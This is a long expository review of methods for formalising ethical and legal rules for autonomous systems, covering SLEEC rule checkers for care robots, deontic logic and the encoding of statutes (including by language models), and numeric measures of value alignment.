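| 3 minutes after the fall | 5:00 | robot can call after 4:00 | robot can call at once |

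The first row is a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition, and the repair doesn't remove it. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid the conflict, but R2 doesn't require it to call that soon. Adding another defeater to the repaired rule, "unless smokeDetected then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes", would remove the conflict, because a fall during a fire would then not start a ban. Here *smokeDetected* is a new measure that stays true while there is smoke.

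Calinescu and colleagues come close to this when they describe the robot's software, which lets a smoke alarm override the ban. The rules do not include this priority, so stakeholders who read and approved only the rules would not know about it. The priority also involves a value judgement that would be hidden if the number of minutes in the ban were changed instead. Shortening the ban reduces the protection for everyone who refuses help after a fall, while an exception for smoke reduces it only during a fire.

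### The person who cannot answer

Calinescu and colleagues classify R3's other fault, the ban on calling for an unconscious person, as over-restrictiveness, because calling help for such a person is part of what the robot is for. With both repairs, the defeater reads:

> **R3′:** unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute

Whether the solver finds this fault depends on how the stakeholders write the purpose. If they write "it must be possible for a person to fall and for the robot to call within four minutes", the original R3 passes, because the robot can call for a person who assents, and one such trace is enough. If they write "it must be possible to call for an unresponsive person on the floor", R3 may still pass, because the logic allows an unresponsive person to assent. The check fails, as it should, only if the purpose describes someone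 who is unresponsive *and* does not assent, or if a separate formula rules out assent by unresponsive people. The solver can therefore prove that the rules leave an unconscious person without help, but only after somebody has thought of that case.

A rule set can pass all these checks and still be a poor one. An empty rule set, for example, has no conflicts or redundancy and can't be over-restrictive. It could fail only the test for insufficiency, which covers only the concerns on the list. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they consider how to tell when a rule set is sufficient an open problem.

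The checks also treat every measure as correct and available at once, but the robot can mishear a "no". Consent may also last for days, while the robot reads its sensors many times a second, so someone has to decide how often it should ask for consent again.

Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not follow them. Calinescu and colleagues describe the software as preventing the call "unless humanAssents holds", with an exception for alarms. Software that worked exactly as described would again leave the unconscious person without help, although the rule it is based on no longer does.

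### What the checkers found

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, including ALMI, a forest-protection drone, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a program that checks data-processing agreements against European privacy law. Eight stakeholders (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 per system, and reviewed them by hand before anyone ran the tool. The analysis took 20 to 46 seconds per system on a laptop, according to the results table.

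The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed any blatant contradictions. It found 20 situational conflicts. Each depended on the values of only two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, which helps explain why careful readers had missed them. The stakeholders also confirmed 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. These add up to 68 faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs gives 63.

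More than half of the faults were therefore gaps in the rules, and 60% of the stakeholders' changes added a rule. In the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, a public file of that robot's rules with the corrections marked, the stakeholders resolved a situational conflict by adding an event, *AskCallHelp*. One fault, in a system that monitors drivers' attentiveness, was too complex to resolve in the session.

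The stakeholders dismissed six further reports as spurious. All six were alleged insufficiencies that arose from concerns worded too broadly. Deciding this sometimes required discussion, as when they debated whether it is bad for a health-monitoring system to let patients disconnect their sensors. The tool had shown that the rules allowed it, but whether patients should be free to do so was a question about autonomy.

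The trial is good evidence that such tools find faults a group has overlooked in its own rules. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform elsewhere, because all eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept the stakeholders separate from the method's developers, but they had no comparison group, and nobody searched independently for situational conflicts that the tool had missed.

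*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor for writing and debugging rules, developed from the software behind N-Check. An earlier version of this tool, or at least the same solver under the same name, found the conflict between partial consent and outdoor tracking in Silva Junior and colleagues' sensor network. Users had complained that the tool's reports listed the value of every measure at every moment. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which removes over 80% of the values. When a rule set is insufficient, it also lists the existing rules that mention the relevant events.

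Kolyakov and colleagues tested the new reports with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, who each used the old version on some systems and the new version on others. All four worked faster with the new version, taking on average about 40% less time to resolve a situational conflict and about 50% less to resolve an insufficiency. With only four people, it is hard to separate the effect of the reports from the difficulty of the cases. The new version also completed words as people typed, which may explain some of the difference. The list of related rules helped when it contained three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole set.

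Reports from the tock-CSP method are even harder for lay readers to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) shows one that consists of a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tocks. The paper's tool, SLEEC-LLM, passes such a report to a large language model with the rules and a description of the robot. The model then generates a plain English explanation of the conflict and two possible repairs.

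In a small trial, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per task to repair a set of four rules that contained deliberate faults. Each group resolved all four with the language model, one in twelve and a half minutes and the other in the full 25, but only two without it. Tiredness may account for some of the difference, because both groups used the model in their first task and worked without it in their second, which was on a different system. Kleijwegt and colleagues counted a repair as successful when the checker found no more conflicts, and did not report whether the repaired rules still expressed the norms the experts had started with.

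## Translating laws into logic, and how far translators agree

The experts in these trials wrote their own rules, so they knew what they wanted each rule to do. Someone translating a statute into logic first has to work out what the legislature's text means, and two careful translators can end up with different formulas.

### Duties that arise from a breach

The SLEEC checkers treat a rule as a statement true of every acceptable history. If the rule is "staff record every dose" and a nurse skips a record, that history is unacceptable, and the rule doesn't specify what should happen next. SLEEC's "otherwise" covers a missed deadline, but it counts the fallback as another way to comply. Law has to keep applying after people break it. For example, a tenant who misses the due date still owes the rent and may also owe interest.

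Deontic logic separates what happens from what ought to happen. O(A) means that A is obligatory, P(A) that A is permissible, and F(A) that A is forbidden. F(A) can be defined as O(¬A), and P(A) as ¬O(¬A). Because O(A) doesn't imply A, "staff ought to record this dose" and "staff did not record this dose" can both be true.

The operators alone are not enough, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with a puzzle that runs roughly as follows:

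1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that applies because someone has broken another one. In English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the rest. Now let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". With ordinary implication there are two ways to write a conditional duty. The operator can go around the whole conditional, as in O(*g* → *t*), or around its second half, as in *g* → O(*t*). Every combination goes wrong, given the usual assumption that duties cannot contradict each other:

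| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O(¬*t*) | contradiction: Jones ought to tell them and ought not to |
| *g* → O(*t*) | ¬*g* → O(¬*t*) | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *g* → O(*t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | both of these redundancies |

A redundancy is as bad as a contradiction here. Since Jones stays at home, *g* is false, and *g* → O(*t*) is true whatever follows the arrow, even if it says that he ought to burn the neighbours' house down. The same flaw made the consent formula for the sensor network vacuous. Likewise, O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) follows from O(*g*), but so does O(¬*g* → *t*), so neither formula expresses a duty to keep quiet.

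### Rules, exceptions and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic gives up ordinary implication for this purpose. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, describe its rules as if-then statements that apply only once all their premises have been established. With ⇒O for a rule whose conclusion is an obligation, Chisholm's sentences could become three rules and a fact:

⇒O *g*  *g* ⇒O *t*  ¬*g* ⇒O ¬*t*  ¬*g*

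The fact that Jones does not go triggers the rule that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. He still ought to go, so he is in breach. The rule that he ought to tell them if he goes doesn't apply, but it isn't redundant, because a rule does not follow from its premise being false. Someone who thinks Jones's duty to go already gives him a duty to tell them could write O(*g*) ⇒ O(*t*) instead, but would then have to rank that rule below the rule against telling them.

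The logic also has an operator, ⊙, for duties that make up for a breach. The rule

dose given ⇒O record it ⊙ report the omission

requires staff to record a dose and, if they fail to, to report the omission. It wouldn't suit Jones, since his silence does not make up for staying at home.

"Defeasible" means that other rules can defeat a rule. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) contains an example from the Australian Copyright Act, slightly simplified here:

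- **r31:** copyright subsists in the work, the person does not own it, the work is literary ⇒O the person does not reproduce the work
- **r40:** the use is a fair dealing, the work is literary, the use is for research ⇒P the person reproduces the work

Suppose a student copies part of a book for her thesis. If her use is a fair dealing, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. The logic then yields no conclusion unless the coder has added the priority r40 > r31, in which case it concludes that she may copy. To prove a conclusion, a reasoner finds an applicable rule for it and shows that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a premise that fails or is beaten by a stronger applicable rule.

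SLEEC ranks exceptions by their order within one rule. Explicit priorities suit statutes better, because an exception may appear many sections away from the rule it qualifies. Some rules are strict and allow no exceptions. The logic also has "defeaters", but the term is narrower here than in SLEEC. A defeater in this logic can block the opposite conclusion but can't establish one of its own.

### Commitments between parties

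The formula O(A) leaves out who owes the duty and to whom. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, propose specifying commitments instead. C(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*) means that the debtor *x* commits to the creditor *y* to bring about *u* if *r* becomes true.

In one example, a physician has committed to sending a patient her free appointment times on request. The patient asks, so the commitment becomes unconditional. The physician offers 14:00 and 16:00, which commits her to confirming whichever the patient chooses. The patient picks 14:00 and so commits to coming. When the physician confirms, she commits to being there at 14:00, written C(physician, patient, ⊤, be there at 14:00), where ⊤ means that no condition remains.

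Chopra and Singh object that Zave and Jackson's scheme specifies one machine, as if a single designer controlled the whole system. In a health system, for example, physicians, hospitals and insurers join and leave freely and run their own software, so designers can specify only the messages between them and what each message commits its sender to. This approach suits such a system but gives a weaker guarantee. A physician can still fail to turn up, and the specification then establishes only that she has broken her commitment to the patient and is accountable for it.

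### Why an encoding is an interpretation

With either notation, someone has to decide when a word applies. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a toy car or a pair of roller skates might or might not count. General words have clear cases and also borderline ones that the rule-maker may never have considered, a feature Hart called "open texture". Writing *vehicle(x)* in a formula still leaves someone to decide whether a bicycle counts. A coder who adds the rule "a bicycle is a vehicle" has made a decision that might otherwise have gone to a court.

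Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, write that coders historically treated turning statutes into code as literal translation, and that recent research questions this. A word-for-word encoding can be wrong in law. Australian courts, for example, ordinarily give a statute its grammatical meaning, but its context, purpose or consequences may require another. Witt and colleagues add further difficulties, such as ambiguous grammar, open-ended lists and overlapping sections. Definitions and case law resolve many of these, but nobody can settle in advance what the facts of a future case will be.

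Mistakes in translating laws into code can be expensive. Witt and colleagues cite the Australian government's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to identify supposed welfare overpayments. Legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

A correct encoding is also hard to define. Horner, Mateis and colleagues point out in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025) that in some jurisdictions only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation, and only of provisions that come up in disputes. For other provisions, researchers can measure whether coders agree with one another or with a chosen reference, but not whether their encodings are correct.

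### Three coders and a copyright act

Witt and colleagues ran such a test in late 2020. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a coding project, encoded parts of the Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each worked alone on four sections about fair dealing. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on the key terms, the basic true-or-false statements from which they would build rules. Each then encoded three other sections alone. In both weeks, each assistant had up to seven and a half hours for the encoding.

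A program compared the coders' results in pairs, dividing the number of terms or rules two coders shared by the average number they had written. The researchers then tidied the code, for instance by removing words like "the" and putting verbs into the present tense, and ran the comparison again.

| Average agreement | Terms, as written | Terms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
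| Week 1, no agreed terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, agreed terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

When coders agreed on terms beforehand, their agreement on terms was much higher, but their exact agreement on rules was almost unchanged. Even after the rules were tidied, the coders shared fewer than four in ten.

Some of the remaining differences are harmless. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" and another might write two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Coders also differ in how finely they split the text. For research and study, one coder used a single term where another used eight.

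Other differences may affect the result when a fact is missing. One section gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", a right over commercial rental. One coder made "not a computer program" a premise of the rule, while another wrote a general rule and a stronger exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound. But if nobody has recorded whether a work is a program, the first version grants no right because its premise has not been established, while the general rule in the second can still grant one.

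The experiment had three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting. The second week's sections may have been easier to encode consistently.

Horner and colleagues misreport these results. They put exact agreement on rules after the meeting at 10% to 30%, but the original range is 0% to 3%. They also swapped the untidied results from the second week with the tidied results from the first. Their summary therefore greatly overstates how often a shared vocabulary led coders to write identical rules.

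*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, an unreviewed preprint, describes a follow-up with eight students in Dhaka, working in two groups of four on much the same sections. The researchers trained them in a fixed procedure for finding terms, duties and conditions. Under the researchers' monitoring, the groups agreed on 88.9% of terms and 86.7% of rules. When they then encoded other sections independently, agreement fell to 46.83% of terms and 18.05% of rules. That is still better than in the first week of the original experiment, so the procedure may help. But the monitored figures can't show that two teams would agree unaided, because the same researchers monitored both groups.

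### Language models that write deontic rules

Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder translates perhaps four or five pages of law a day and that many coders burn out. The researchers therefore tried language models on 22 short passages of an Australian telecommunications code that deal with complaints. They compared the output with 52 reference rules that people had written.

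The models assigned the right deontic operator every time but made mistakes in the conditions. They sometimes joined two conditions with "and" where the text meant "or", or left out the general duty to which the other rules were exceptions. GPT-4o, given all the passages at once, wrote 36 rules, of which 29 (80.56%) fully matched the reference. The paper's text attributes this result to a fine-tuned version, but its results table lists the plain one. Those 29 rules cover only a little over half of the 52 reference rules. A fine-tuned version wrote 45 rules, which matched 36 of the 52.

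These scores partly measure whether a model shares the habits of whoever wrote the reference. One passage requires a supplier to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe *or* who want their complaint treated as urgent. The reference set has rules only for the unhappy customers, so models lost marks for also covering those who wanted urgent treatment. The size of the reference set is also uncertain, since Horner and colleagues counted 52 rules but the researchers who used it earlier reported 36.

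A shared vocabulary seems to have helped the human coders, but it backfired with the models. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier terms, the models reused those terms more often but in the wrong places, and the team dropped the idea.

The perfect score for operators also calls for some caution. One passage forbids suppliers to disclose personal information "except as required to manage a Complaint" with the industry ombudsman. A sample answer in the researchers' prompt turns this exception into a duty to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks. Treating it as a permission would be more cautious, since an exception to a ban does not normally create a duty. However, the words "as required" give some support to reading it as a duty, so a lawyer could defend either interpretation.

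### Finding the cases on which formulas disagree

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares encodings of legal rules by the decisions they produce. Comparing their wording makes equivalent encodings look different and can miss differences that matter. Vernie and Grabmair asked nine language models to formalise ten provisions of EU law, each as a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. For each provision, a language model then compared all nine trees in a single step and identified the conditions that meant the same thing. A solver took the trees two at a time and searched for combinations of facts on which they gave opposite answers.

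Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half were logically equivalent. The amount of structure two trees shared barely predicted how many disagreements the solver would find. Vernie and Grabmair grouped similar disagreements and selected 148 representative edge cases, which a model turned into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

One of these stories concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer such things as race or political opinions. The prohibition does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In simplified form, let *c* mean that a system sorts people in the prohibited way, *l* that it labels or filters lawfully acquired datasets, and *e* that it categorises biometric data for law enforcement.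 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then disagree about when the prohibition applies:

- Gemini: *c* ∧ ¬(*l* ∨ *e*)
- Claude: *c* ∧ ¬(*l* ∧ *e*)

Gemini's formula lifts the prohibition if either exception holds, while Claude's requires both. If a company sells police forces a system that infers race from the shape of people's faces, and the system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets, then *c* and *e* are true and *l* is false. Gemini's formula allows this system, while Claude's prohibits it. Eight of the nine models split evenly on this case, and the question did not arise for the ninth because of how its tree was structured.

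Lawyers disagree about this clause too. Vernie and Grabmair, who take no side, report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

The solver's method also brings out a second case, which they do not discuss. If a firm outside law enforcement labels lawfully acquired photographs by race, *c* and *l* are true and *e* is false. Claude's formula, at least in this simplified form, prohibits that, although the clause expressly exempts it. The narrower reading, as Vernie and Grabmair describe it, is that police use also requires lawfully acquired data. With *a* for "the data were lawfully acquired", a better formula for it would be:

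*c* ∧ ¬(*l* ∨ (*e* ∧ *a*))

This formula allows the labelling. Whether it allows the police system depends on how the police got their data, which is not in the story.

The method finds disagreements, so it can't find mistakes that all the models share. In a case about a gym contract, the solver exposed one model's error in combining two conditions. But that model had also misinterpreted one of the conditions, and one of the models that disagreed with it had misinterpreted it in the same way. The models also had only the text of each article, without the definitions, guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult. Nobody measured the accuracy of the model that matched the conditions.

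### Checking rules against company records

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) tests programs that encode a law against independent records, not only against another reading of the law. Under Korean law, small and medium-sized enterprises can get tax, finance and procurement advantages, and listed companies must state in each annual report whether they qualify as one. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements for the years 2015 to 2023, wrote a program that applied the law to each company's figures, and in November 2026 had four language models write their own programs.

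Bae's program agreed with 89.1% of the companies' statements. (About two-thirds of the statements claimed the status, so a program that always said yes would have scored 66%.) The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in the test, depended on the yardstick:

| Legal text the model received | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.9% | 86.6% |
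| current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| exactly the right provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |

A model given the right provisions agreed almost perfectly with Bae's reading but disagreed with the companies' reports about one time in nine. Supplying those provisions raised the model's score by five points when measured against Bae's reading, and by less than half as much when measured against the companies' reports. Some of the improvement therefore came from matching Bae's reading more closely, including where it differs from what companies report.

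The companies assess themselves, so they can also be wrong. Nor does every disagreement come from misreading the law. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements and attributed about a third to ownership rules that the program left out, and about a quarter to companies that had used up a grace period before the data began. Bae chose the start date of the grace period by checking which date fitted the companies' statements better. This raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%, but the chosen date also fitted better for companies that were not used to choose it.

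The records were most useful for one disputed sentence. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. The disputed sentence excludes these companies from the ordinary three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. This could mean that they can't use the grace period until their transitional status ends, or that they can never use it. None of the words is especially vague, but the two readings give different answers in 189 of the company-years. The companies' statements fit "never" in 130 of these and "not until then" in 59. The split had been close before Bae corrected errors in how a script had read the reports.

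A practising lawyer also favoured "never", but Bae found no court or ministry that had decided the point. The statements show how companies applied the sentence, which is useful to know before relying on a program, but they don't settle what the sentence means.

A smaller comparison in the same work shows open texture in official decisions. German hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they expect to do enough of them, and insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospitals below the required number, the share that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% within four years of decisions. A program can compare a hospital's count with the threshold, but it can't tell from the count alone whether an insurer's doubts are justified.

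## Values as preferences, weights and scores

Two designs may obey every rule and still differ in how well they serve stakeholders' values. Some researchers therefore represent values with numbers, which let them compare designs, trade one value off against another and combine the views of several people.

### A value as a preference between states

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) treat a value as a preference over states of the world. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same to one in which women earn less. For a person *a*, a value *v* and a change from one state to another, the preference is a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means *a* prefers the new state as far as *v* is concerned, a negative number means *a* prefers the old one, and 0 means *a* is indifferent.

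A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, payday increases a worker's money by the full salary, and under a 20% income tax it increases it by 0.8 times the salary. To find how well a norm is aligned with a value, Sierra and colleagues look at the paths (sequences of steps) that the world can take under the norm:

alignment = (sum of the preferences for every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

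Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues use a random sample of paths of a fixed length. Many other models assume a function that measures how far each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers rarely formalise this function, and names Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

They test the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. One of their measures of equality is the gap between the players' total gains as a share of the larger total. The preference for a step is the amount by which it reduces this share,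 so the intermediate states cancel out and only the first and last matter.

Suppose Ann always cooperates and Bob defects in five of ten rounds:

| Norm | Ann's total | Bob's total | Gap as a share of the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30 | 75 | 0.60 |
| Flat tax | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Incremental tax | 15 | 35 | 0.57 |

The incremental tax scores slightly better, as it does in the published simulations. But it leaves each player with 3 whether both cooperate or both defect, so they no longer gain anything by cooperating together. The equality score doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only the gap.

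The result also depends on the preference function. Sierra and colleagues offer four versions of "equality", and one of them prefers any state in which the person has gained more, regardless of the gap. With that version and the same style of play, no tax ranks first and the incremental tax ranks last. The formula works with any function labelled "equality", so people still have to check that the function represents equality.

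In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) apply much the same formula to a car that starts out safe. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm that kept a dangerous car dangerous would also score 0. The scores are therefore informative only for comparing norms from the same starting point. Driving fast scores −0.22 from the safe start, so driving slowly is better. The formula also gives every path equal weight, so a very rare accident counts as much as an ordinary safe journey. Sierra and colleagues suggest using probabilities where they are known. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their version has not been validated empirically.

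### What an average hides

Write p(*a*, *v*) for person *a*'s preference for some change with respect to value *v*. Sierra and colleagues suggest averages as a simple way to combine preferences over a set of values *V* or a group of people *G*:

p(*a*, *V*) = sum of p(*a*, *v*) over all values in *V* ÷ number of values

p(*G*, *v*) = sum of p(*a*, *v*) over all people in *G* ÷ number of people

Suppose a care home is considering cameras in shared bedrooms. In one room, one resident scores the cameras +1 and the other scores them −1. In another room, neither resident cares, so both score them 0. Both rooms average 0, even though cameras would distress someone in the first room and nobody in the second. Taking the lowest score instead gives −1 and 0, which separates the two cases, but it also lets one mildly unhappy person outweigh any number of enthusiasts. Barez and Torr warn that the choice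 between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of combining preferences can profoundly affect the result.

Averaging gives the same result whether one combines the values or the people first, but other functions may not. Suppose Ann rates the cameras +1 for security and −1 for privacy, while Bob rates them −1 for security and +1 for privacy because he expects staff to walk in less often. Taking each person's lowest score and then averaging the two gives −1. Averaging their scores for each value first and then taking the lowest gives 0. Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of functions to future work.

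Any such combination assumes that security and privacy can be measured on a common scale. Sierra and colleagues accept that their approach eventually requires this assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that representing values as utilities neglects the possibility that values are incommensurable.

### Choosing a tax system by its scores

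*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses alignment scores to design norms. Its simulated society has 200 members with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the members pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten members are evaders, who pay only when the authorities catch them. The members form five wealth groups of 40, and the norms consist of 12 numbers: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half), and the additional fine.

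Montes and Sierra scored the state of the society after ten rounds instead of the change at each step. For equality they used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who are in the poorest group) − 1

They then ran a genetic algorithm separately for each value. It starts with random sets of norms, simulates each set 500 times, combines the best-scoring sets into new ones, and repeats.

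| | Norms chosen for equality | Norms chosen for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Additional fine | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

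The norms chosen for equality set fairly similar tax rates for all groups, so the rich pay more in absolute terms. The money is then returned fairly evenly. The norms chosen for fairness are much harsher. In the two richest groups, the tax and fine together exceed a caught evader's wealth, so the evader loses everything. The poorest group receives only 2% of the fund, which makes it hard to leave. But that group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest people are stuck there too, and the fairness score does not count them. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish law-abiding citizens.

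They also conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, because the norms chosen for equality score −0.28 on fairness. This treats 0 as the starting point, but evaders begin at random positions, so about a fifth of them start in the poorest group, which gives a fairness score of −0.6. The norms chosen for equality raise the share of evaders in that group to 36%. These norms are therefore much worse for fairness than norms designed for it, but better than no norms at all.

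The Shapley values they calculate also support this. A norm's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its share of the improvement over an unregulated society. The values for the norms chosen for fairness add up to 1.51. Subtracting that from 0.93 puts the unregulated society at about −0.58, close to the −0.6 expected by chance.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, add a combined score for equality and fairness. They multiply the two scores, and make the result negative if both are negative. This works badly when only one is negative, because lowering the positive score then improves the combined score if the negative one stays the same. For example, if fairness is at −0.28, an equality score of 0.95 gives a combined score of −0.27, while an equality score of 0.10 gives −0.03.

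### Learning weights from behaviour

People who share the same values may still differ in how important they consider each one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent these differences as weights. In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency (travel time) as about sustainability (fuel). Both scores are costs, so the driver chooses the total closer to zero:

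| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is slower, because the fuel saving makes up for the lost time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that such weights depend on the units. Halving the unit of time doubles the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals become −9.2 and −9.6, so the driver should take the city route instead. Calling one value "twice as important" as another therefore has a definite meaning only when the units are fixed.

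The example also shows that one choice reveals little about a driver's weights. In the original units, any driver who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability will take the highway. An observer needs to see many different choices to narrow down the weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect such choices in a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Each action leads to the next state with some probability and earns several rewards, here one per value. The researchers learn the rewards and the weights separately.

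A neural network learns the rewards by reproducing labels on pairs of action sequences. Each label measures how much better the first sequence serves the value than the second. If the sequences have alignments *A* and *B*, the label is *e*^*A* ÷ (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*), which is 0.5 when they are equal and close to 1 when *A* is much higher. To learn an agent's weights, an algorithm starts with arbitrary ones and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares this with how often the observed agent takes each action in each state, adjusts the weights, and repeats. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

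They tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible even at great risk. In the second, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes through a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's. The researchers gave the simulated agents known weights and checked whether the method could recover those weights.

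For the firefighters, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the learned models correctly predicted more than 99% of preferences between random pairs of action sequences. For the drivers, the models reproduced the chosen routes perfectly and predicted at least 95% of preferences, but some of the weights were wrong:

| One type of driver | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
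|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver doesn't care about fuel, but fast roads also use less fuel in this network, so a driver who cares a little about fuel would choose the same routes. The error shows up when a faster route uses more fuel. Suppose a new route is equally comfortable, saves one unit of time and uses four more units of fuel. The real driver would take it, because the time saved is worth 0.67 to them and the extra fuel doesn't matter. The learned weights give the route a negative score (0.45 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.15), so the model wrongly predicts that the driver will reject it. A model can therefore predict someone's choices perfectly in familiar conditions and still be wrong about their values.

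The tests show that the method can recover weights from agents that use them, but not that people make decisions this way. The labels came from an exact formula instead of human judges, and the algorithm had access to the agents' full decision rule, not just a sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results apply to real data. They also assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value, which they concede may not hold in a multicultural society. They suggest going beyond a flat list of weights by using the hierarchies of values and related concepts developed by Osman and d'Inverno. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) bases its model on research in social psychology.

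### An option that no weighting selects

Suppose a care home resident sometimes wanders at night. The robot can lock the door, leave it open, or leave it open and alert a nurse. The options score as follows:

| Option | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 10 |
| Leave it open and alert a nurse | 4 | 4 |

Neither of the other options is better than the alert on both values, and many people would choose the alert, but no weighting can select it. Let *w* be the weight of safety and 1 − *w* the weight of autonomy. The other two options score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), and the alert scores 4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least one half, so one of the other options always scores at least 5. If a nurse consistently chose the alert, a program that learned weights from her choices would still return numbers, but they would not explain those choices.

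One could defend the weighting by noting that if the robot locked the door every other night, both values would average 5, which is better than 4. Averaging makes sense for decisions where gains and losses even out over time, but it is a strange way to treat someone who would spend half her nights locked in.

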